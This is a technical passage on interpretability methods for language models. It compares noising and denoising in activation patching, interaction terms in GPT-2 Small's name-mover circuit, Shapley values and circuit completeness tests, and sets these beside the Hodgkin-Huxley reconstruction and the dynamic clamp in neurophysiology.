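The experiment varies the component under study and its bypass, meaning everything that carries information around the component. Each can be clean or corrupted, which gives four runs. Let $Y$ be the logit difference, indexed by the component's state and then the bypass's, with 1 for clean and 0 for corrupted.

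| | Bypass clean | Bypass corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| **Component clean** | $Y_{11}$, the ordinary clean run | $Y_{10}$, denoising |
| **Component corrupted** | $Y_{01}$, noising | $Y_{00}$, the ordinary corrupted run |

Later components are free to react in all four. Denoising compares the two runs on the corrupted prompt, and the result is the pure indirect effect, or PIE. Noising compares the two runs on the clean prompt, and the result is the natural indirect effect, or NIE:

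$$PIE = Y_{10} - Y_{00}, \qquad NIE = Y_{11} - Y_{01}$$

The difference between them is the interaction term:

$$INT = NIE - PIE = Y_{11} - Y_{10} - Y_{01} + Y_{00}$$

So noising measures PIE + INT, which is the component's effect when everything around it is corrupted, plus the change in that effect when its surroundings are clean. The total gap between the clean and corrupted runs, $Y_{11} - Y_{00}$, is the sum of PIE, INT and the effect of the bypass alone, $Y_{01} - Y_{00}$.

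Papers use these names differently. In 2001, Judea Pearl defined the natural indirect effect as what Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the PIE. Checking which run the researchers patched is a safer way to compare papers than relying on the name.

### OR, AND and plain addition

Heimersheim and Nanda used two logic gates to explain why noising and denoising can give different results. In an OR gate, the behaviour appears if either the component or its bypass is clean, while in an AND gate both must be clean. A third case, in which the component and its bypass each add half of the output, is useful for comparison.

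| | $Y_{11}$ | $Y_{10}$ | $Y_{01}$ | $Y_{00}$ | PIE | NIE | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Addition | 1 | ½ | ½ | 0 | ½ | ½ | 0 |

Noising does not detect a component in an OR gate, because the bypass can produce the output without it. Restoring only one of the two components that an AND gate needs also has no effect, so denoising does not detect that component.

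Heimersheim and Nanda give an invented example of the second case, a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron responds when both words are present there. If the corrupted prompts are random words, noising identifies the head, the neuron and both words' embeddings, but denoising identifies only the neuron. This is because restoring the head brings back "Nobel" but not "Peace", whereas restoring the neuron brings back the result of all the earlier steps.

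### When the interaction vanishes

Suppose the output depends on the residual stream through some function $\Psi$. Changing the component's output by $\delta_M$ changes the result by roughly the slope of $\Psi$ times $\delta_M$. If the bypass also changes, by $\delta_B$, the slope may be different at the new point, and the amount by which it differs is the curvature of $\Psi$ times $\delta_B$. The interaction is therefore a product of all three:

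$$INT = \delta_M^{\top}\,\bar{H}\,\delta_B, \qquad |INT| \le \|\delta_M\|\;\|\delta_B\|\;\max\|\nabla^2\Psi\|$$

Here $\bar H$ is the average of $\Psi$'s matrix of second derivatives over the region between the four runs, and the maximum is the largest size that matrix reaches in the region.

For example, suppose the stream is a single number and the later computation squares it. The component and the bypass both write 0 in the corrupted run. In the clean run, the component writes 1 and the bypass writes 2. The four outputs are 9, 1, 4 and 0, so the interaction is 9 − 1 − 4 + 0 = 4. The formula gives the same result, since the second derivative of a square is 2 and 1 × 2 × 2 = 4. If both changes were half as large, the interaction would be 1.

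The interaction is therefore zero if changing the prompt leaves the component's output unchanged (in which case the component's effect is also zero) or leaves the bypass unchanged. It is also zero if the effects of the component and the bypass add, as they always do when the later computation is linear. The bound requires a smooth function, but each of these conditions also guarantees zero interaction in networks with kinks, such as the toy network with its $\max(0,\,3-s)$.

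Transformers rarely meet the conditions exactly. Even the output of a head in the last layer goes through the final normalisation, which is nonlinear.

Networks built by hand often do meet them. Tracr compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer. Researchers use these transformers to test methods for finding circuits because they know the correct circuit in advance. Tracr keeps each variable of the program in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined 129 compiled programs from the InterpBench collection. In 99 of them, the interaction was below 0.00001 for every component and every pair of inputs. In the other 30, it was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching a component changed the output.

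A method that ignores interactions between components can therefore score perfectly on most of these programs and still fail on a trained language model. Such benchmarks can be used to rule out bad methods, but a high score is only weak evidence that a method is good.

### How much the rankings change

Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched every attention head in both directions and ranked the heads by average NIE and by average PIE. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings are identical.

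| Task in GPT-2 Small | Difference between clean and corrupted prompts | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Making a verb agree with its subject | One word changes between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| Mary and John | The two names change places | 0.919 |
| Mary and John | Three unrelated names, none repeated | 0.509 |
| Completing "from the year 1732 to the year 17" | The first year ends in 01 | 0.513 |

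A gender-bias task fell in between, at 0.603. The figures for the last two tasks were even lower in larger models, down to 0.15 for the names task in GPT-2 Medium and 0.10 for the years task in GPT-2 XL.

The bound predicts this pattern, because similar prompts change both the component and the bypass less. But the correlation weights every head equally, and most heads do little on any one task, so some of the disagreement could come from changes in the order of heads that barely matter. The results for individual heads show that this doesn't explain all of the disagreement. These results are from the Mary and John task with unrelated names, averaged over 1,000 pairs of prompts, and the ranks are out of 144 heads.

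| Head | Role | PIE | INT | NIE | Rank by PIE | Rank by NIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate-token | 0.000 | 0.544 | 0.544 | 63 | 5 |
| 4.11 | Previous-token | 0.001 | 0.451 | 0.451 | 62 | 7 |

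Restoring head 9.9 in a corrupted run raises the logit difference by 2.6, but corrupting it in a clean run lowers it by only 0.3. Head 9.6 is a more extreme case, since it is the second most helpful head by denoising, but a researcher who used only noising would conclude that it is one of the three most harmful heads in the model.

Heads 3.0 and 4.11 affect the output almost entirely through interaction with other heads. They help the model detect that a name is repeated. No name is repeated in the corrupted prompt, and the heads that pass on and use information about the repetition are still processing that prompt, so restoring one early head has no effect.

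The effects behind these averages also varied a lot between prompts. For 22 of the 26 heads in the circuit, the standard deviation of the PIE across prompts was larger than its average. Even a reliable average over 1,000 prompts can therefore differ a lot from a head's effect on the next prompt.

### From single components to pairs

The INT of a head measures its interaction with the whole of the rest of the model at once. To find out which other components are involved, a researcher has to patch components together. For two components A and B, both noised in the clean run, Vaidyanathan and colleagues write the joint effect as

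$$NIE_{A,B} = NIE_A + NIE_B + xINT_{A,B}$$

The last term, the cross-interaction, is also the amount by which A's effect changes once B is ablated. It combines four runs in the same way as INT, but with the opposite sign. In an OR gate, ablating either component alone has no effect and ablating both has an effect of 1, so the cross-interaction is +1. In an AND gate, ablating either component alone has an effect of 1 and so does ablating both, so the cross-interaction is −1.

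Backup head 10.2 is an example of the first kind. Its effect grows when the name movers are removed, and its cross-interaction is 0.26 with all three name movers together and 0.15 with head 9.9 alone.

You can't tell from a negative INT which components can substitute for a head. Head 10.10 has an INT of −0.37, but its cross-interaction with the name movers is only −0.015, even though its resemblance to a name mover suggests that they would substitute for it.

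MLPs interact in the same way. In the task with years, earlier researchers had described the first few MLPs of GPT-2 Small as a chain, with most of them relying on earlier ones. If so, ablating one should make the others less useful, and their cross-interactions should be negative. MLP 0's interactions with MLPs 1, 2 and 3 are negative, as expected, ranging from −0.29 to −0.39. But ablating MLP 1 reduces performance by 0.374, ablating MLP 2 reduces it by 0.517, and ablating both reduces it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum. These two MLPs partly do the same job, so testing them separately understates their combined effect.

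The sign of a cross-interaction is harder to interpret when one of the components is harmful. Head 8.6 has a cross-interaction of −0.50 with head 5.5, which supplies it with information, and +0.63 with head 10.7, which lowers the score of the right name. The positive value reflects the fact that ablating 8.6 halves the damage that 10.7 does, from 1.25 to 0.62. It does not mean that the two heads can replace each other. Heads 5.5 and 10.7 both have a positive INT, so this single-head measure cannot distinguish their relationships with 8.6.

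The sign of an interaction can mislead even when both components are helpful. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) compares joint and separate ablations of attention heads and MLP neurons in medical language models. In one model, AlphaMed-8B, the joint effect was 1.8, or 24 per cent, smaller than the sum of the separate effects. The paper interprets this as redundancy. By the reasoning above, however, ablating two substitutes together should do more damage than the sum, as it did for the name movers and their backups. A shortfall would be expected if the heads and neurons lie on the same path, so that ablating either already breaks it. The AlphaMed-8B result is also a single measurement. The other models showed interactions of at most 0.36, which the paper does not interpret because they lack replication.

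### Larger sets

GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triples and about $2 \times 10^{43}$ sets of all sizes. Even the 26 heads of the known circuit form 67 million sets. Nobody can test every set, but testing only pairs could miss interactions among three or more heads.

*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) proves that pairwise scores can miss or misrepresent a three-way interaction. Its example has three inputs that are each 0 or 1, and an output that is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. If any one input is random, the output is 1 half the time, whatever the other two are. So when the researcher gives random values to the inputs being left out, no single input or pair appears to have any effect, and only all three together determine the output. Some standard pairwise scores are therefore zero for every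 pair. Others spread the three-way effect over the pairs as values of plus or minus ¼, which look like pairwise interactions that do not exist.

If a group of components is small enough, researchers can test every combination of ablated and intact components. Aghilar and colleagues ran all 1,024 combinations for ten heads from the Mary and John circuit. They recorded each head's lowest and highest effect across all combinations of the other nine. Head 8.6 always helped, by between 0.32 and 1.82. The effect of head 10.0 ranged from −0.25 to 0.78, and that of head 9.6 from −1.21 to 0.19.

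A range like this is less misleading than a single score, but its endpoints are the lowest and highest of 512 values, so they are sensitive to noise. They also depend on which ten heads the researchers picked. The other 134 heads were not held fixed, so their outputs could still change in response.

### Closer prompts, or both measures

The simplest way to deal with interaction is to choose clean and corrupted prompts that are nearly the same. This works for verb agreement, where the rank correlation is 0.996, but it can also hide the components the researcher is looking for. If the corrupted prompt only swaps Mary and John, a name is still repeated, so the heads that detect repetition contribute less to the difference between the runs. All four induction heads then drop out of the top 26 by noising, although one of them, head 5.5, ranks second when the names are unrelated.

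Heimersheim and Nanda recommend using similar prompts to explore what each component tracks, and a wide range of prompts to confirm a proposed circuit. Small variations in the prompts also make denoising more sensitive and noising less sensitive, so the two methods differ less.

A researcher can also report both measures. This takes one extra patched run per component and gives the interaction for free. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, build a method on this idea. They search for a circuit by noising and again by denoising, and then compare the connections that each search finds:

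- A connection found only by noising belongs to an AND gate.
- One found only by denoising belongs to an OR gate.
- One found by both belongs to a gate that adds its inputs.

In Chen and colleagues' experiments, OR gates typically joined several backup paths for one function, while AND gates often joined paths with different functions that were all necessary. The sorting depends on the threshold each search uses to separate important connections from unimportant ones. If one search is stricter than the other, connections whose effects simply add will end up in the wrong class, so they also measure how well the two searches match. Three classes are also rather few for describing a model in which the harm done by head 10.7 depends on head 8.6.

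*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) measures the damage from removing a whole set of attention heads and the recovery from restoring it in each direction of patching. The score therefore includes the interactions between heads in the set.

Patching and zero ablation shouldn't be combined in this way, because they are different operations and don't estimate the same quantity. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) found that their effects clearly differed in all five cases it examined in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. It also found that the effect of ablating two components in different layers together was not the sum of their separate effects.

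### Searching a part of the combinations

A researcher who can't test every set can choose which to test by starting from a known group. Gong and colleagues did this when they compared each head's effect with the name movers present and with them removed. They prove that the difference between the two effects is exactly the sum of the interactions, of every order, between that head and the group. With three name movers, each candidate head has seven interactions: three with one name mover, three with two, and one with all three. A researcher can find their sum with two runs per candidate, plus two that all candidates share, without measuring any of the seven separately.

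The procedure has two weaknesses. Interactions of opposite sign can cancel in the sum, and the researcher has to know which group to remove.

The weights may help shorten the list of pairs to test, without requiring any interventions. Ahmad and colleagues measured how closely the direction in which a main neuron writes aligns with the directions that later components read. Across the 81 later directions they studied, this alignment had a rank correlation of 0.73 with how strongly each one responded to the neuron. It doesn't predict whether the response opposes or supports the neuron. It also correlated about as well with the size of a direction's ordinary effect, so it may partly pick out components that are important anyway.

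*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with the same first author, does not use a chosen group. It noises random sets of heads, and in some versions it also holds, or pins, some of the later components at their clean values so that they cannot compensate. In the Mary and John task, the backup heads score higher than the name movers without pinning, 0.74 to 0.14. When the score also averages over pinned components, the name movers score higher, 1.16 to 0.60.

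The method avoids testing every set of heads by learning which sets are worth testing. Each head has a number that controls its chance of being drawn, and training raises this number for heads in sets with large effects. The sets start large, to catch heads that matter only in combination, and then shrink to separate the heads within a set that has a large effect. On Llama-3.1-8B, this took 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task, compared with 97 minutes for noising every head in turn. In the two smaller models, it was two to eight times slower than noising each head.

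Training the method on sets of heads worked better than training it on one head at a time, but the gain over ordinary noising was much smaller. Each method was scored on how completely ablating its top heads disabled the behaviour, across fifteen combinations of model and task. The set-trained method scored 0.65 with one fixed setting per model and 0.67 with settings tuned for each task, while ranking heads by their separate noising effects scored 0.64. Pinning all the eligible components made the results worse in GPT-2 Small and Llama. In Qwen3, it made the chosen heads more specific to the task but less effective at disabling or reproducing the behaviour.

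So the interactions that are striking in individual heads may not matter much for listing the important ones. Head 9.9 still ranks 12th under noising, so a list of the top 25 heads includes it. The interactions matter more if the aim is to describe what each head does.

### Sharing out the interaction with Shapley values

The Shapley value, from game theory, divides a joint result fairly among the players who produced it. If we restore the parts of a corrupted network one at a time, in every possible order, a part's Shapley value is the average rise in the output when that part is restored.

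With only two parts, the component and its bypass, there are two orders. If the component comes first, the rise is the PIE. If it comes second, the rise is the NIE. Its Shapley value is therefore

$$\phi_M = \tfrac12\,(PIE + NIE) = PIE + \tfrac12\,INT$$

This formula assigns half of the interaction to each side. It would give head 9.9 a score of 1.43 and head 5.5 a score of 0.55, so neither head's effect disappears as it does under one of the two patching methods.

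The drawback is that the score no longer shows how the component works. The formula gives ½ in the OR, AND and plain addition cases, so a researcher who saw only the score could not predict whether removing the component would destroy the behaviour, halve it or leave it unchanged.

Shapley values also add up to the total by construction, so a correct sum is again no evidence that the division is meaningful.

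Calculating exact Shapley values takes little compute when there are only a few players. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) uses them to divide an attention head's importance among its queries, keys and values, which requires only eight combinations. With more players, researchers estimate the values from a sample of combinations. *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values* (2024) approximates them for attention heads on tests of grammar.

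In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) studied Mixtral 8x7B, a language model in which a routing network sends each token to a few of many specialised subnetworks, called experts. They ranked the model's 256 experts by their Shapley values on arithmetic, then removed experts while the model solved school maths problems. Removing a single top expert harmed performance about as much as removing the 70 lowest-ranked, and removing the top 40 reduced accuracy to zero. The Shapley values separated important experts from unimportant ones quite well.

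The Shapley values were less reliable at predicting the effect of a particular removal. Removing the lowest-ranked expert slightly raised accuracy, but removing the lowest five lowered it by 4 per cent on average. This is to be expected, because a Shapley value averages over every possible state of the other experts, while a removal tests only one.

### Interaction as a finding

Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude in their first paper that researchers should study interaction instead of trying to eliminate it. They cite a study of *H. pylori*, a stomach infection, in which drinking alcohol appeared to cause infection in younger people and prevent it in older ones. An average over all ages would hide both results. Physiologists have also learned from interactions. For example, the link between calcium entry and the potassium current led Meech and Standen to a second type of potassium channel.

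The straight lines that Ahmad and colleagues found, with slope $\gamma$, are another reason to treat interaction as part of the mechanism. A later component's contribution changes by $2\gamma$ when the dose goes from −1 to +1, and this change is roughly its interaction with the earlier neuron. Ahmad and colleagues describe $\gamma$ as related to the interactions that Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also found that INT grew almost in proportion to how far they moved a head's activation from its clean value toward its corrupted value. The interaction, like the counterweights, therefore probably operates in the intact model too.

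In GPT-2 Small, the signs of PIE and INT separate several known groups of heads. The name movers have a positive PIE and a negative INT, the negative name movers have the reverse, and the heads that detect repetition have a PIE near zero and a positive INT. But Wang and colleagues had already identified these groups by other means, and the heads in this circuit have unusually distinct functions. Vaidyanathan and colleagues warn that when a function is spread over many components, the interaction between any two of them will be a mixture that is hard to interpret. In such a model, a large INT would show that a head's effect depends on other components, but the researcher would still need group ablations to find out which ones.

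## Testing whether the isolated parts explain the whole

The best evidence for Hodgkin and Huxley's 1952 separation of the sodium and potassium currents came from recombining them. They had held the voltage fixed to study the two conductances separately. They then wrote equations for both conductances, let the voltage vary in the calculation, and compared the result with a real action potential.

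### Rebuilding the action potential

In modern signs, the membrane equation becomes

$$C\,\frac{dV}{dt} = -\bar g_{Na}\,m^3h\,(V-E_{Na}) - \bar g_K\,n^4\,(V-E_K) - \bar g_L\,(V-E_L) + I_{inj}$$

The textbook chapter *The Hodgkin–Huxley Model of the Action Potential* lists the constants for an axon that rests at −65 millivolts. The maximum conductances $\bar g_{Na}$, $\bar g_K$ and $\bar g_L$ are 120, 36 and 0.3 millisiemens per square centimetre, and the equilibrium voltages are +50, −77 and −54.4 millivolts. The variables $m$, $h$ and $n$ range from 0 to 1 and set how much of the maximum sodium and potassium conductances is available. Depolarisation raises $m$ quickly and $n$ slowly, and lowers $h$, which ends the sodium current.

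All three variables follow the same kind of rule. For $n$, it is

$$\frac{dn}{dt} = \alpha_n(V)\,(1-n) - \beta_n(V)\,n$$

The rates $\alpha_n$ and $\beta_n$ depend only on the present voltage, so they are constant while the clamp holds the voltage fixed. $n$ then approaches $\alpha_n/(\alpha_n+\beta_n)$ exponentially, with time constant $1/(\alpha_n+\beta_n)$. Hodgkin and Huxley could therefore fit a curve to the record at each voltage, calculate the two rates from the fit, and look for a formula relating them to voltage.

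At rest, for example, their formulas give rates of 0.058 and 0.125 per millisecond, so $n$ is 0.32 and the potassium conductance is about 0.37 millisiemens. At −40 millivolts the rates are 0.193 and 0.091, so $n$ rises towards 0.68 with a time constant of 3.5 milliseconds, and the conductance increases about twentyfold, to 7.6 millisiemens.

Hodgkin and Huxley used the fourth power of $n$ because the potassium conductance rises after a delay but falls without one. A fifth or sixth power might have fitted the delay better, but they didn't think the improvement was worth the extra complication.

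After checking that the equations reproduced the clamped currents, Hodgkin and Huxley removed the clamp from the calculation. They set the injected current $I_{inj}$ to zero, started the voltage 15 millivolts above rest and calculated how it changed in small time steps, which took three weeks on a hand-operated calculator. The resulting action potential had about the right height, shape and duration. The calculated threshold was about 6 millivolts above rest, compared with about 8 in the real axon.

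An impulse that travels along the axon also depends on current from neighbouring stretches. This adds a term to the right side of the equation:

$$\frac{a}{2R}\,\frac{\partial^2 V}{\partial x^2} = \frac{a}{2R\,\theta^2}\,\frac{d^2V}{dt^2}$$

Here $a$ is the axon's radius, $R$ the resistivity of its interior and $\theta$ the impulse's speed, which is assumed constant. Hodgkin and Huxley had to guess values of $\theta$ until the calculated voltage returned to rest after the impulse, because a wrong value made it diverge towards infinity. This gave a speed of 18.8 metres per second, about 11 per cent below the 21.2 they measured in the axon whose radius, resistivity and capacitance they had used.

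The equations also predicted how axons behave under other conditions. In the model, a second shock soon after an impulse had almost no effect, and a slightly later one produced a smaller impulse than usual, as in real axons. If a current held the membrane 30 millivolts below rest and then stopped, the model fired, as real axons often do. It fired because the negative voltage had lowered the potassium conductance and made more sodium channels available.

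### What the reconstruction tested

Hodgkin and Huxley took their constants entirely from clamp records and did not adjust them to improve these predictions. They add that adjusting them would have been very hard, since they usually could not tell in advance how changing one equation would affect the result.

The reconstruction also tests whether the current was divided correctly between sodium and potassium, which the clamped total cannot do. In the earlier worked example, a broken assumption turned a sodium current of 1.5 and a potassium current of −0.5 into estimates of 1.375 and −0.375, and both pairs add up to 1.0. If those currents flow at 0 millivolts and the voltage then jumps to +30 before the conductances can change, the driving voltage shrinks from 50 to 20 millivolts for sodium and grows from 77 to 107 for potassium.

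| | Sodium current at +30 mV | Potassium current at +30 mV | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True split | 0.60 | −0.69 | −0.09 (outward) |
| Wrong split | 0.55 | −0.52 | +0.03 (inward) |

If the split were wrong, the model would keep depolarising after the real membrane had started to recover. An error that cancels out at one fixed voltage can therefore show up when the voltage changes.

The calculated impulses differed from the recorded ones in several ways. Their peaks were too sharp, the falling phase had a small hump and ended too abruptly, and the voltage dropped too little just after a shock. Too few sodium ions and too many potassium ions swapped places with ions of the same kind across the membrane. Hodgkin and Huxley traced several of these faults to the missing delay in the potassium conductance. The impulse calculated after a negative hold supported this explanation. In that case,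 $n$ starts lower, so the potassium conductance rises later. The calculated peak was higher and rounder, and more sodium was exchanged. Hodgkin and Huxley had no satisfactory explanation for the excess potassium exchange.

Hodgkin and Huxley also cautioned that equations of a very different form could probably have described the clamp data and predicted the impulse equally well, so the agreement was no evidence for the particular molecular mechanism they had in mind. Later experiments justified this caution by showing that the channels' inactivation is coupled to their activation, whereas the equations treat $m$ and $h$ as independent. The reconstruction did establish that fairly simple conductance changes, controlled by voltage, are enough to explain the impulse.

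### The dynamic clamp

The 1952 test took place on paper. Since the early 1990s, physiologists have been able to test a simulated conductance inside a living cell. Prinz, Abbott and Marder, in *The dynamic clamp comes of age*, describe the cycle, which a computer repeats thousands of times a second:

1. The electrode measures the cell's voltage $V$.
2. The computer works out the conductance $g$ that the simulated channels would have, given the present and past voltage.
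3. It multiplies $g$ by the driving voltage to find the current.
4. The amplifier injects that current, and the cell's voltage changes in response.

With positive current flowing into the cell, the rule is

$$I_{inj} = g\,(E-V)$$

where $E$ is the simulated conductance's reversal voltage. A voltage clamp supplies whatever current will keep $V$ constant. A dynamic clamp supplies the current that a particular set of channels would carry and lets $V$ change, so the simulated channels and the real ones can affect each other. A negative $g$ cancels some of a conductance that the cell already has.

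One experiment used this method to find out why a neuron's action potentials in the sea slug *Aplysia* broaden when the neuron fires repeatedly. Drugs that block two potassium conductances removed the gradual broadening, because even the first action potentials were then broad. This could have been a side effect of the drugs, but the gradual broadening returned when the experimenters left the drugs in place and simulated the two missing conductances. In another cell, without the drugs, subtracting the same conductances partly reproduced the drugs' effect.

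The method can also compensate for damage caused by the measurement. Pushing a sharp electrode into a leech heart neuron makes a small leak in its membrane, and the neuron stops firing in bursts. Cancelling 6 nanosiemens of leak brought the bursts back. Without this correction, the electrode would have accurately recorded the voltage of a cell that was no longer behaving normally.

Researchers can use simulated synapses to test whether a proposed circuit is sufficient to produce a pattern of activity. In one experiment, two lobster neurons isolated from their circuit began to fire alternately when the dynamic clamp made each inhibit the other.

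Simulated channels imitate only the electrical effects of real ones. *Complex excitability and "flipping" of granule cells*, a recent study that added simulated sodium and potassium channels to neurons, notes that no actual channels enter the membrane. The electrode also doesn't bring in the sodium or calcium that real channels would carry, so a simulated sodium current should not open the sodium-activated potassium channels described earlier. The simulated sodium conductance also had to vary between cells. The experimenters used 50 nanosiemens for 10 of their 17 neurons, but four others needed 100 and two needed only 10.

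### Replacing a computation in a network

In a network, the counterpart of the dynamic clamp is a replacement component that computes its output from the current residual stream. Ordinary patching instead inserts a fixed value, whatever happens elsewhere in the run. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, calls fixing a value a hard intervention and replacing the computation a soft one.

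In the toy network, component A writes 2 and component B writes $\max(0,\,3-s)$, where $s$ is the stream's value. Suppose a researcher thinks that B computes $3-s$. The table compares the real network with two altered versions. The first fixes B's output at its ordinary value of 1, and the second replaces B with the proposed formula.

| A writes | Output with the real B | Output with B fixed at 1 | Output with $3-s$ in place of B |
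|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 (ordinary run) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 | 3 |

All three agree in the ordinary run, so their agreement there is little evidence that the researcher has understood B. The fixed value fails when the researcher changes A to 0, and the formula fails when the researcher changes A to 5.

The transcoders used to build attribution graphs are large-scale replacements of this kind. Extra nodes correct the transcoders' errors, so the rewritten model always matches the original on the prompt under study, and the match isn't evidence that the features are right. A harder test is to run the transcoders without the extra nodes. When Ameisen and colleagues did this for the 18-layer research model, the rewritten model predicted the same next token as the original on about half of a varied set of prompts.

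### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Most circuit studies use a weaker test that requires no formula for any component. The researcher ablates everything outside the proposed circuit and checks whether the behaviour remains. Wang and colleagues set out three criteria for their circuit in GPT-2 Small. Let $N$ be the whole network, $C$ the circuit, and $f(X)$ the average logit difference when only the components in the set $X$ work normally and the others are ablated.

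- Faithfulness: $f(C)$ should be close to $f(N)$.
- Completeness: for every subset $K$ of the circuit, $f(C\setminus K)$ should be close to $f(N\setminus K)$. Removing the same parts from the circuit and from the whole network should have the same result.
- Minimality: for every component $v$ in the circuit, there should be some subset $K$ of the others such that removing $v$ as well as $K$ makes a large difference.

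The toy network shows why faithfulness isn't enough. With zero ablation, its output depends on which components are working:

| Working components | A and B | Only A | Only B | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

A circuit that contains only B is perfectly faithful, because it outputs 3 like the whole network. But it isn't complete, because it leaves out A. Removing B lowers the whole network's output to 2 and the circuit's to 0. A circuit with both components passes all three tests. Removing A changes nothing while B is present, but lowers the output from 2 to 0 once B is gone.

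Completeness is the closest of the three to the 1952 test because it tests whether the explanation still holds under new conditions. It is also the hardest to establish, because a circuit of 26 heads has too many subsets to test them all. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets, groups of heads with the same function, and subsets found by a greedy search to maximize the mismatch. The circuit did fairly well on the first two, but the greedy search found subsets with large mismatches, which showed that the circuit was still missing something.

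Even a circuit that passed every test would explain less than the Hodgkin-Huxley equations do, because its attention heads still run on the network's own weights. An equivalent experiment on the squid axon would block every channel except the sodium and potassium channels and check that the axon still fired. This would show that those channels are sufficient for firing, but not how they respond to voltage.

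### Removing the circuit, the rest, or everything

Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the 26 heads of this circuit, then the other 118, then all 144. They noised the heads at every position, using the same 1,000 pairs of prompts with unrelated names as before, and let the MLPs' outputs change in response. The table gives the change in the average logit difference.

| | Other 118 heads intact | Other 118 heads ablated |
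|---|---|---|
| **Circuit intact** | 0 | −1.44 |
| **Circuit ablated** | −4.75 | −3.68 |

Ablating every head lowers the logit difference by 3.68, less than the 4.75 from ablating the circuit alone. The drop was also smaller on 860 of the 1,000 prompts. Ablating only the remaining heads lowers the logit difference by 1.44, so if the two groups acted independently, ablating both would lower it by 4.75 + 1.44 = 6.19. The cross-interaction between the groups is therefore about −2.52 (the figures are rounded).

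The other heads therefore have opposite effects in the two rows. Ablating them lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, so they were raising it. When the circuit is ablated, removing them as well raises the difference by 1.08, so they were shifting the output towards the wrong name.

Only attention heads move information between positions. If every head's output comes from a prompt with different names, no information about which name was repeated can reach the end of the sentence, and on average the model should have no preference between "Mary" and "John". If so, the ordinary logit difference would be about 3.7, close to the 3.56 that Wang and colleagues reported. Removing only the circuit leaves the difference near −1.1, so the model prefers "John".

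A plausible reason is that some of the other heads promote names that appear in the text. "John" appears twice, so they would promote it slightly more. The circuit normally outweighs this effect. The same heads may also supply information that the circuit uses, which would explain why they help when it is intact. The knockouts don't test this explanation, but they do rule out any in which the other heads have a fixed effect.

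They also show that the damage from removing a circuit is not the circuit's share of the behaviour. If it were, the 26 heads would account for 129 per cent of the behaviour. In 2024, Shi and colleagues cut connections in the same circuit instead of ablating heads, and found that cutting every connection in the model did less harm than cutting only the circuit's connections.

### The score depends on the ablation

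The same figures give a faithfulness score. If the ordinary logit difference is about 3.7 and ablating the other heads lowers it by 1.44, the circuit keeps about 61 per cent of the behaviour. Wang and colleagues reported 87 per cent for the same 26 heads. They replaced the other heads' outputs with averages instead of values from a single prompt, and they counted each head as part of the circuit only at certain positions in the sentence.

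Both scores are correct, but they measure different things. Miller and colleagues showed in 2024 that such scores are very sensitive to seemingly unimportant details of the ablation. They concluded that the score reflects the researcher's choices as well as the circuit, because the ablation determines what task the circuit has to perform.

Méloux and colleagues treated a circuit as a statistical estimate and found that a standard automatic method could return quite different circuits when they resampled or reworded the prompts. A circuit found on one set of prompts may therefore partly reflect the choice of prompts.

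### Causal scrubbing

Ablation tests whether a component matters, but a proposed explanation usually also includes a claim about what information the component carries. Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research introduced causal scrubbing in 2022 to test such claims. The researcher replaces each activation with its value from another input that should be equivalent if the explanation is right.

Suppose that, according to the explanation, a head's output encodes only whether the repeated name came first or second in the sentence. For each prompt, the researcher replaces that output with the head's output on another sentence that has different names in the same order. If the head also passes on the name itself, the replacement will carry the wrong name, and the model's performance should drop. The full method does this for every component at once, working backwards from the output. Parts of the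 network that are irrelevant under the explanation receive values from random inputs.

A good score is weaker evidence for an explanation that allows fewer replacements. If the explanation says that every detail of every activation matters, the only permitted replacement is the original value, so the model's performance cannot change. Errors can also cancel, for instance if one wrong replacement raises the logit difference and another lowers it by the same amount.

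### How certain a score is

Asiaee addresses a different weakness of these tests, which is that researchers often report a single average without saying how precise it is. Certified Interventional Fidelity requires them to specify in advance which inputs and interventions the average covers, and then puts an interval around it. For a score between 0 and 1 and a number of tests $n$ fixed in advance, a simple interval has half-width

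$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $\delta$ is the accepted chance of error. With 2,000 tests and $\delta = 0.05$, this is 0.03. It no longer holds if the researcher keeps checking the result and stops when it looks good. The simplest interval that allows for such checking is more than twice as wide, about 0.07. A more efficient one, which takes advantage of how little the scores vary, brought it down to about 0.005 for circuits in GPT-2 Small.

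Researchers can also concentrate on interventions that seem likely to expose a failure. They then give these tests less weight in the average, so the result still describes the original set of interventions.

On the Mary and John task, Asiaee started from corrupted prompts and restored the clean outputs of circuits of 3 to 13 heads. Each circuit recovered 96 or 97 per cent of the behaviour on average, and even the three name movers recovered 96 per cent. With the efficient interval, 110 tests were enough to establish that the name movers recovered at least 90 per cent.

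Restoring the three heads' clean outputs also brings back the result of every earlier step, so it does not show that those heads explain the task. The score caps recovery at 100 per cent, which hides cases where the restored heads overshoot.

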